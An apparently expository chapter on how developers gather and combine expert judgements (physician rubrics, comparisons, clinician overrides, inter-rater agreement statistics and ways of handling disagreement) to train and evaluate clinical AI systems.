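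A developer's view of a model can depend on which specialists judge it. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) asked two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors to compare answers about hospital patients without knowing which model wrote them. The surgeons preferred the team's own model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons, and the family doctors did in 48.0%. The surgeons judged spine cases and the family doctors judged obesity cases, so the gap can't be attributed to the judges alone. But their comments also differed. The surgeons wanted every possibility listed because missing one could be negligent, while the family doctors objected to exhaustive tests that a hospital can't afford.

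Financial experts cost more than physicians. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reports that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers writing prompts and building financial models at $150 an hour, about six times the $24 that Lyu and colleagues paid physicians. Financial experts' standards also don't transfer well between firms. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, point out that institutions have different compliance rules, permitted data and definitions of risk. Their solution is to have experts write general guidance once, then have language models research and check a rubric for each new question. Analysts preferred these rubrics in a blind review, but the team built them to test research systems and hasn't used them to train a system that advises clients.

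### What the experts see

Questions typed into a chatbot often leave out facts that a prescription depends on. A physician comparing two answers about pneumonia can choose the one that includes a question about kidney function, but can't tell whether a dose is right for the patient if the user didn't provide blood test results.

Hospital records allow a better test. Nagar and colleagues cut the record of each hospital stay at a random point and asked the model about the next decision, showing it only what came before, which is roughly what a doctor on the ward would have known. The questions at least made sense to the four physicians judging them, who dismissed none as clinically invalid in 230 rubric-writing cases and only one in 1,000 comparisons.

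The answers experts are shown also limit what their labels can teach. If neither answer about the woman with pneumonia contains an overdose, the expert's choice can't teach the system to avoid one. Developers therefore have good reason to include dangerous answers, especially ones that read well. They should also hide which model wrote each answer. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) did this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, where clinicians picked the best and worst of three to five AI-written notes.

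A machine-written draft is harder to hide from experts, because their job is to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' judgements shifted towards a language model's suggestions, but left open whether specialists would be less influenced. Nagar and colleagues' study of physicians offers limited evidence on this. The surgeons marked about 17% of the machine-written criteria as unsuitable, reworded 3.4% and added some of their own. The family doctors marked 6% as unsuitable and didn't reword or add any. The family doctors' drafts may have been better. It may also be easier to strike out a bad criterion than to notice a missing one, which would be the more worrying explanation for a safety rubric.

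### Comparing, scoring, editing and writing rubrics

Developers like comparison partly because it is fast. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds per painting when comparing and 27.3 seconds when scoring. A person can take in a painting at a glance, though. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people needed 419 seconds to compare two long answers to difficult questions.

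Also marking the passages they liked and disliked brought the total to only 455 seconds. Each disliked passage yielded an extra training pair, so one item produced about ten pairs instead of the one that a plain comparison gives. For a clinical system, knowing where the fault is may be more useful than having the extra pairs, because a physician can mark "full dose" in an otherwise excellent answer to show exactly what is wrong. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found that a simple categorical judgement took just under a minute, while a spoken explanation of the reasoning afterwards was the most informative kind of data and by far the most expensive.

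Scores can show that a physician finds both prescriptions unacceptable, which a comparison between them can't. Edits provide even more information. If the physician corrects the dose, the developer gets a pair of prescriptions that differ only in the part that was wrong, and the corrected version may be one the model would never have produced by itself.

Writing a rubric takes the longest. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the medical software company Canvas Medical, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for AI-generated notes of patient visits. After choosing the best and worst notes for a visit, the clinician wrote weighted criteria. A language model then scored both notes three times, and the rubric passed only if

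$$\min(\text{scores of best note}) > \max(\text{scores of worst note}).$$

Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed the check. It is a sensible way to test whether the criteria express their writer's preference, but it also discards judgements that a language model can't apply. Clinicians named treatment plans and patients' emotions among the hardest things to turn into criteria, so the discarded rubrics may not be a random sample.

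Clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, which comes to $29.50 at $100 an hour. A language model wrote one for two cents. In the last three of seven experiments, the rankings of notes from clinicians' rubrics agreed about as closely with those from the model's rubric (median Kendall's tau of 0.42–0.46, where 1 means identical order) as with each other (0.38–0.43). This was partly because clinicians agreed with each other less than in earlier experiments, since the notes had improved and now differed little in quality. The rubrics measured whether a note recorded the visit faithfully, so agreement between two rubrics doesn't show that they would agree on which treatment would harm a patient.

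Some evidence suggests that model-written and physician-written rubrics differ in clinical detail. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with those that physicians wrote for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models. Models given no examples produced rubrics that covered the general intent but missed much of the fine clinical detail.

### What five minutes per example allows

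Lyu and colleagues had physicians choose between two answers to each question, then edit a rubric drafted by GPT-5.1. The model received the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician flagged wrong, vague or missing criteria, and a second checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round of review. The physicians settled 5,297 rubrics in one round, 1,083 in two and 654 in three, an average of 1.34 rounds.

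The 111 physicians spent 632.2 hours on this, at a cost of $15,172.80. That is about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 for each of the 7,034 examples, which seems like little time for the number of tasks involved. Each example needed three preference labels, then a review and a check in each round, or $3 + 2 \times 1.34 = 5.68$ tasks on average. If the hours cover all of these tasks, each took an average of 57 seconds. If they cover only the rubric work, each rubric task took about two minutes.

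Two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Some answers were no doubt shorter, and a physician can reject a terrible one after a sentence, but an average of one or two minutes still leaves little time to look up a drug interaction, calculate a dose for failing kidneys or consult a guideline. The judgements will therefore be first impressions, based mostly on what physicians know offhand. These are still useful, because an experienced physician may spot a dangerous dose in seconds.

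Asking three people helps less than one might hope. Take again the lethal dose that 27% of physicians miss. If they err independently, the majority gets it wrong with probability

$$3(0.27)^2(0.73) + (0.27)^3 \approx 18\%.$$

If they miss it because none of them knows the drug, the figure stays at 27%.

For the same money, a developer could instead collect about 5,400 careful comparisons by a single physician, at seven minutes each over 632 hours, with no second opinions or rubrics. Spending most of the time on cases where a mistake could be fatal seems better than either extreme. Routine questions could be judged quickly, and prescriptions could go to a pharmacist who consults reference books.

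### What the physicians' work added

Lyu and colleagues used the rubrics, which cost $15,000 in physicians' time, as rewards to train a small Qwen3 model (4 billion parameters) with GRPO. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 5.2% to 22.9%, slightly above GPT-5.1 Instant's 20.8%.

Most of the 17.7-point change didn't depend on the physicians' editing. Training on GPT-5.1's unrevised drafts brought the score to 21.2%, so the revisions account for 1.7 points. The physicians contributed more than this, since the drafts were built around the answer that physicians preferred. A comparison with drafts built around the users' choices would have shown how much the physicians' labels contributed.

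| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics (LLMEval-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Machine drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Rubrics revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics made from general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| The same, with more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

The revised rubrics did slightly worse than the drafts on the safety and ethics questions of LLMEval-Med, a second medical test. The difference may be noise, but it counts against assuming that a physician's edits automatically make a model safer.

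HealthBench also consists of criteria that physicians wrote. The model learned from one set of physicians' criteria and then did better on another. This shows that what it learned also applied to new questions and new physicians, but it doesn't show whether people who followed the model's advice would come to less harm.

The table's last two rows come from an attempt to reuse expert judgement on new questions. Lyu and colleagues sorted the finished rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and 21 types of task, then grouped similar criteria. GPT-5.1 summarised each group, and physicians edited the summaries into 119 general principles. One principle is that the model should say what it can't know without an examination and avoid definite doses in such cases. For any new question, GPT-5.1 can look up the relevant principles (about 23 on average) and turn them into a rubric. The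 team produced rubrics for another 16,872 questions with no physician reading any of them. A larger model (30 billion parameters) trained this way went from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard.

The method favours advice that recurs. Each round of summarising condensed about 60 criteria into one, so a warning about one antibiotic in one kind of patient probably remains only as a reminder to consider other illnesses. The physicians did correct one such gap by adding a category for surgery and other procedures, which the automatic grouping had under-represented.

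### Whether the experts know the outcome

Telling experts what happened to the patient before they judge the treatment is risky, because knowing the outcome can bias their judgement. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch physicians written cases with a randomly chosen ending. The table shows the share who rated identical care as adequate.

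| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed no such effect. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, found an effect like that in the other three cases among 62 physicians who supervise trainees. The physicians scored the same reasoning 5.25 out of 10 when the patient came to harm and 6.26 when the patient recovered. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the first score is a fail and the second is a pass.

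If the woman with pneumonia dies, a physician who knows this is likely to rate the choice of antibiotic lower even if no better one existed, so the label would partly reflect bad luck. A good outcome can also mislead. In every case van Sassen and colleagues used, the trainee had failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis, and supervisors seem to have forgiven this when the outcome was good.

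Experts should therefore judge first with only the information available at the time. The developer can then reveal the outcome and ask whether it points to anything the expert overlooked, keeping the two answers separate. Lee and colleagues apply the same rule in finance by setting a cutoff date and not allowing later sources to support an expected answer.

Nagar and colleagues took the opposite approach and let a language model read the rest of the hospital stay before writing each rubric. The rubrics are based largely on what the hospital team did next, although the researchers describe them as grounded in outcomes. A useless treatment that doctors habitually give would therefore count as the right answer. They also left out every patient who died or returned to hospital within two years, so the data contain hardly any cases in which usual care ended badly.

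### OpenAI's physician reviews

OpenAI collects judgements on a far larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June 2026. The company works with over 260 physicians in 60 countries, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. If these physicians did all the reviews, they have averaged about 2,700 each. They judge whether a response is accurate, clear, complete, cautious enough and useful, and point out where it misses context, sounds too confident or should tell someone to seek care.

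OpenAI says that the reviews become rubrics and evaluation criteria, which researchers use to measure its models, and that physicians' feedback "informs how ChatGPT responds to health questions". The reviews could serve as training rewards, or researchers could use the scores to decide what to fix. OpenAI doesn't specify which in the announcement, and it gives no agreement rate or time per review. It credits recent improvements to both better models and the physicians' work. The programme shows that physicians help define a good answer at OpenAI, but it can't show how much safer their preferences have made the product.

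Physicians also tested ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version for medical professionals, before its release. They tried 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. With one response per conversation, about 28 would have failed, and TechTarget doesn't report how serious those failures were. (OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test with physician-written criteria, at the same time.)

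### Learning from overrides

Developers can collect expert judgements from a system already in use without hiring labellers. Whenever a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the developer can record a preference for the clinician's action. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for learning from these overrides, but they report no results yet. They work for Altitude, a company in this business.

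Clinicians' responses to recommendations are an attractive source of judgements because there could be so many of them. One estimate is that 50 clinicians managing chronic diseases would respond to 500,000–750,000 recommendations in six months, compared with about 21,000 preference labels in ClinAlign. Each clinician would have to respond to 400–600 recommendations a week, or one every four to six minutes of a 40-hour week, while also seeing patients. At that pace, many of the responses will be hasty.

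They also mean different things. Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something missing from the record, such as that the patient doesn't take the tablets | The information the system uses |
| Judgement | Has the same facts and disagrees | The reward model |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks the time or staff today | Nothing |
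| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | The system's information about the organisation |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill, perhaps with more help for that clinician |

Clinicians rarely state which type applies, so a classifier has to infer it from their past behaviour, what they did instead and any reason they selected.

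The last type can cause what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. SGLT2 inhibitors are drugs that cut the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. Suppose a system correctly recommends starting one, but 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist instead, because they have little experience with the drug. A system that follows the majority will treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it. The bias would do the most harm where advice could help most, on sound treatments that many clinicians don't yet feel able to give.

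Their remedy is to give skilled clinicians more weight. If clinician $k$ has estimated skill $c_k$ between 0 and 1 in the relevant field, the probability of preferring action $a'$ to the recommendation $a$ becomes

$$P(a' \text{ preferred to } a) = \sigma\big(w_k\,[R(a') - R(a)]\big), \qquad w_k = b_0 + b_1 c_k,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $b_0$ is the weight that everyone gets and $b_1$ is the extra weight for skill. Each clinician's term in the training objective is also multiplied by $w_k$. Near a tie, a clinician therefore pulls on the reward in proportion to $w_k^2$.

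Whether this rescues the drug depends on the settings. Singh and colleagues use a skill of about 0.2 for the inexperienced group. Suppose the other 15 have a skill of 0.9 and all accept the recommendation, and that $b_0 = 1$.

| Extra weight for skill, $b_1$ | Pull of the 35 who refuse | Pull of the 15 who accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 15.0 | Drug suppressed |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 31.5 | Drug suppressed |
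| 1 | 50.4 | 54.2 | Drug narrowly favoured |
| 3 | 89.6 | 205.4 | Drug favoured |

The method also needs a way to identify skilled clinicians. At first it would rely on credentials and experience. Later it would rate clinicians by how well the reward model predicts their choices, retrain the reward model with more weight on the higher-rated clinicians, and repeat. This is circular, because clinicians who agree with the model gain more influence over it. A doctor who keeps rejecting a drug for good reasons that aren't in the record could be rated as unskilled. If the highly rated clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting makes the model more likely to learn it.

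Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and propose checking the trained reward model against patient outcomes, starting again if the actions it favours are associated with worse ones. But patients whose doctors override a recommendation differ from those whose doctors accept it, so this check has the same confounding problem as the AI Clinician. They say it would need careful causal methods.

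Acceptances are no easier to read. One of their imagined clinicians accepts 95% of everything, and her approval says almost nothing about the advice.

The hardest problem arises once the system has learned to stop making a recommendation. Nobody can then accept or override it, so if dropping it was a mistake, no new data can correct that. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation that refers too few patients to cardiologists, perhaps because of how it is paid. The system learns to stop suggesting referrals, and overrides fall, which looks like success. Meanwhile, the few patients who needed a specialist get worse, and nothing in the records connects this to the missing advice. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back low-ranked recommendations on test cases, checking the system against guidelines, and tracking what it no longer recommends.

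## Handling disagreement between experts

When several experts judge the same case, developers usually combine their judgements into a single label for the model to learn from. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the assumption behind this step, that combining conflicting answers recovers the true signal. The assumption is reasonable if physicians disagree because one was tired and misread a dose, but much less so if they lacked a fact they needed or want different things from a good answer.

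### What the agreement statistics mean

Kappa corrects for lucky agreement, and luck depends on how common each label is. OpenAI's HealthBench test gives an example. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that physicians decided a response met a given criterion 77% of the time. Two people giving that verdict at random, at the same rate, would agree $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 65\%$ of the time. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, so

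$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36.$$

If "met" and "not met" had been equally common, the same 77.5% would have given a kappa of 0.55.

Papers also describe the same kappa value in different words. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) uses a popular scale on which 0.553 is "moderate". *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter scale for pairs of judges, on which 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak" and "strong" starts at 0.80. The physicians' kappa of 0.47 in ClinAlign is moderate on the first scale and weak on the second.

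For numerical scores, researchers more often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}$ is variation from some judges being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variation. If a single judge's ICC is $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges' ratings has an ICC of $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

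An ICC can be low because the judges disagree or because the answers barely differ. If every answer deserves about 4 out of 5, even small disagreements between judges will be larger than the differences between answers.

### Missing facts in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. Each case combined a conversation, a response and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the variance in the labels into components.

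| Source of variance in the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The 2.4% measures only how lenient each physician is in general, so it doesn't show that physicians are nearly interchangeable. Suppose one physician is strict about referrals and relaxed about doses, and another is the reverse. They could pass the same number of responses but often disagree about which ones, and all of that disagreement would appear in the model as unexplained.

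Only part of the unexplained variance is disagreement, because it also includes differences between responses that meet a criterion and those that don't. Based on the kappa calculated above, about 36% of the variance is common to both physicians judging a case, and the criterion accounts for 16 points of that. So roughly 20 of the 82 unexplained points come from differences between responses that physicians agreed on, and roughly 60 come from physicians judging the same case differently.

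Most attempts to explain the disagreement failed. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered it by only 0.06 percentage points, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. Missing information did matter. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and these tags covered 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
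|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

True ambiguity had no effect, possibly because physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that a response should express that uncertainty.

The tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so they are poor at predicting which cases experts will disagree on. Supplying the missing facts could still be worthwhile. If that reduced disagreement in the last group to 13.2%, disagreement across these cases would fall by nearly a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%. This estimate is optimistic because conversations with missing context may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

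Experts also disagree about when a case has too little information. For *OpenMTB-Audit*, two oncologists labelled 50 cancer cases that already had reference labels. One matched all 50, while the other matched 34, including 19 of the 20 labelled "unsupported" but only 1 of the 10 labelled "insufficient information". The study suggests that one oncologist may have applied the definitions strictly while the other considered what they would do in practice.

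No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. The share could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy with atypical cells twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. A developer can measure this inconsistency with little extra work by slipping some repeated cases into each expert's workload.

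### Conflicting standards among psychiatrists

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clear the response was about its own limits. They didn't know which model had written each response.

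The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.269 overall. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the overall ICC to 0.525. By the formula above, a panel would need 9 psychiatrists to reach 0.75 overall and 32 to reach it on boundaries.

Experts disagreed widely on the most dangerous topics. Their ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 for self-harm. Jafari and colleagues describe these as the widest splits, although responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations had a slightly higher figure, 0.602. Attention-deficit disorder had the lowest, 0.461. The gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The larger concern is that the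 experts agreed no better on topics where a bad answer could lead to someone's death.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities for a good response. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, because a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed the person's culture and circumstances, which the system usually can't know.

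These differences explain much of the disagreement on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C therefore gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. Averaging the two experts' scores for those 163 responses gives a 3, which matches neither expert's standard.

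The evidence on harm is less clear. C gave the highest harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood), which Jafari and colleagues interpret as C seeing the most danger in the responses. But their methods section defines 5 as the best score on every factor. If the experts scored harm that way, C saw the least danger. Scores this close to the top of the scale also leave little room for differences between responses, which by itself lowers the ICC.

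### How far the two studies conflict

HealthBench suggests that better case information would reduce disagreement somewhat, while the psychiatrists' interviews suggest that no amount of information would make A and C agree about boundaries. These findings can both be true because HealthBench physicians answered yes or no to a specific criterion, which leaves less room for personal philosophy than rating empathy on a five-point scale. Where the physicians' philosophies did conflict, the effect would mostly fall in the unexplained variance, so the 2.4% is not evidence against such conflicts.

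Three raters are enough to show that qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much after training together. C rated boundaries 2 almost every time, which can't be explained by carelessness. But only one rater held each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person, or show how common C's standard is among psychiatrists. All three raters had trained in the United States. The narrow confidence interval around the overall ICC (0.245 to 0.293) applies only to these three raters, and another three might agree much more or much less.

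HealthBench has many physicians, but 94.1% of its cases had exactly two judges. When those two disagree, there is no majority, and no way to tell whether one of them holds an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided.

### What a majority vote can fix

As with the lethal dose that 27% of physicians miss, a vote helps only if the judges make their mistakes independently. For three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability

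$$0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4\%$$

If the judges all make the same mistakes, the panel's accuracy stays at 70%. Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. The middle column below shows a case where all the judges get the same 20% of cases wrong and are independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest, which again makes each judge right 70% of the time overall.

| Judges | Independent mistakes | 20% of cases fool everyone | Same mistakes |
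|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% | 70% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 80% | 70% |

A model trained on many cases can average out independent labeling mistakes even without a vote. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits after replacing half the training labels with random wrong ones. Its error rate on new digits rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%.

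Experts' mistakes are often not random, though. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found 823 pictures of skin lesions that all their neural networks got wrong; chance would have produced about three at most. They showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of these difficult pictures and 80 easier ones that all the networks had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on the easier pictures and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Of the difficult pictures on which most of the dermatologists agreed, 14 showed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and the majority diagnosis was wrong for all 14.

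Wrong reference labels are unlikely to explain this. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of 254 of the 823 labels, and tissue samples had confirmed 245 of those. The result doesn't measure how often experts make the same mistake, because the team chose images the networks had already misclassified, and some were blurred. But it shows that adding more dermatologists to a panel may not help when they all make the same mistake, and a vote would likewise not remove a bias that experts share.

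### Discussing disputed cases

In adjudication, experts usually discuss a disputed case until they agree, or a senior colleague decides. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tested discussion on 1,958 photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage from diabetes. Three retina specialists graded every photograph alone, then discussed those they disagreed on. Individually, they had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the final consensus rated moderate or worse. By majority vote they had caught 88.1%, and they identified the remaining 11.9% through discussion.

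These numbers are based on treating the consensus as correct, so discussion was bound to score higher. The reasons for the errors are better evidence that discussion helps. A specialist reviewed the mistakes made by a majority of three other eye doctors, and attributed 36% to missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and 20% to marks in the image that weren't disease. In a discussion, a colleague can point out a missed bulge and the first doctor can look again.

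Discussion takes a lot of experts' time, but a developer doesn't need it for every case. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million photographs graded without discussion. They used grades reached through discussion for only 3,737 photographs, to guide choices such as image resolution. The model graded about as well as individual specialists.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that, to agree, one expert would have to abandon a defensible standard, and that a long discussion might produce conformity that looks like agreement. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that when a senior colleague settles a dispute, that person's label is one more opinion, since a different senior colleague might have decided the other way.

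A developer could still make the boundaries dispute more manageable by replacing the five-point scale with two questions, one asking whether the response states that it comes from an AI and the other whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably give the same answers to both. They would still disagree about whether responses must state that they come from an AI, but the developer would have to make that decision openly instead of letting an average hide it.

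### Keeping the split in the data

Instead of resolving a disagreement, a developer can train on it. If a share $q$ of the judges prefer answer *a* and the reward model gives *a* a lead of $\Delta$ over *b*, the loss for that pair becomes

$$-\big[q\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big],$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. If two of three physicians prefer the narrow antibiotic, the best lead is $\log 2$, or 0.69. With a majority label, $q$ is 1 whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0, and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models both ways, on the share of judges and on the majority's choice, to compare them.

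Later training can undo this care if the drift penalty is weak. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.69 for the narrow drug takes a model from recommending the two drugs equally often to recommending the narrow one 99.9% of the time. The doctor using the system then doesn't see the experts' disagreement, even though the reward model still reflects it.

A share or an average also can't distinguish experts who all find an answer mediocre from a group in which half like it and half are alarmed by it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that when several people rate the same answer, their scores often form separate clusters rather than scattering around a mean. It therefore trains a reward model to produce a whole distribution of scores. The developer of a clinical system could then penalise an answer that a sizeable minority of physicians consider dangerous, even if its average score is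 good.

Experts sometimes seem to disagree only because they were asked to pick a single best answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable. On 79% of 107 questions, keeping only the most accepted answer would have discarded another that at least two of three people accepted. Chua and colleagues attribute this to different cultural and practical points of view, but the 79% isn't evidence for that, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would have given about 80%. The participants were also lay people judging questions about values. Still, a physician can easily find two antibiotics acceptable, and asking only which is better gives them no way to record that.

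Keeping a record of how experts split also matters for testing. Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists and read by three others. When the five were unanimous, the others matched their label about 95% of the time. When the five split 3–2, the others matched the majority 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Mixing unanimous and split cases can make a weak model look good. In spotting tubes and other medical devices in the X-rays, the radiologists' F1 score (which combines missed findings and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was 0.98 on unanimous cases, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. On cases with a 3–2 split, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, and the models scored about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts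 Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes another option, using metrics that compare a model's answer with the probability of each label instead of a single correct label.

### Modelling each judge

If some experts are more reliable than others, a model can learn which ones. Guan and colleagues used 126,522 retinal photographs that 54 doctors had graded on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated their earlier grade 70.7% of the time. The researchers tested three ways of using these grades, treating the consensus of three retina specialists as the correct answer.

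| What the network learned | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Each doctor's opinion separately, then averaged | 21.86% |
| The same, with a learned weight for each doctor | 20.58% |

Modelling each doctor separately and weighting the models removed about one error in seven without any new grading. Each weight depended on how well that doctor's model helped predict the other doctors' opinions, so the method cannot give a doctor more weight for being right when everyone else is wrong.

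Dawid–Skene models have the same limitation. They estimate each judge's error rate without a known right answer, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes. A typical version starts with the majority's answers, estimates how often each judge departs from them, gives the more reliable judges more weight, and repeats until the answers stop changing. When Guan and colleagues corrected their labels with a later method of this type, the error rate fell by only 0.09 percentage points.

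Sylolypavan and colleagues tested whether selecting experts by consistency improved a model's predictions of patient outcomes. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow rated how ill patients were in the same 60 snapshots of hospital data, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.383. The researchers trained one model on the majority vote of all eleven and another on the majority vote of only those whose ratings a model could reproduce well. On 2,600 records from a different hospital database, both models had to identify patients who died or left intensive care alive within the next hour. The model trained on all eleven consultants had an F1 score of 0.254, and the model trained on the selected consultants had a score of 0.438.

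This is some evidence that leaving out inconsistent judges helps, but the result could plausibly have another explanation. The test counted only the most extreme ratings as correct, and some consultants rarely used them. When the researchers used five hours of readings and a more forgiving cut-off, the second model was only slightly better. Choosing judges for their consistency is also risky because they can be consistently wrong, like a physician who always gives the full dose regardless of kidney function.

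### Showing the disagreement or deferring

A decision-support system can give advice without settling a dispute between experts. For the woman with pneumonia, it could report that most specialists would choose the narrower drug, that a minority would start with the broad one because she might deteriorate before the laboratory result arrives, and that a recent resistant infection would favour the broad drug. The doctor can then find out whether she has had one. Reporting both views is most useful when the disagreement depends on a fact that someone at the bedside can check.

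The system could also defer, by asking for a second opinion when experts are likely to disagree. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained a model to predict disagreement from photographs of the retina. Their measure was the probability that two doctors would give different grades,

$$U = 1 - \sum_l p_l^2,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of doctors who chose grade $l$. A 3–2 split gives $1 - (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48$. Given one photograph with high disagreement and one with low disagreement, the model ranked them correctly about 78% of the time. Raghu and colleagues didn't test whether the extra opinions led to better care.

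Predicting disagreement about written advice is harder. Borgohain and Mariathas tried this on HealthBench and ranked pairs correctly 58% of the time using simple features such as length, and 48.5% of the time using a numerical summary of the text's meaning, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers can't yet rely on such a detector to notice contested answers, and may do better to have panels of experts list contested topics in advance.

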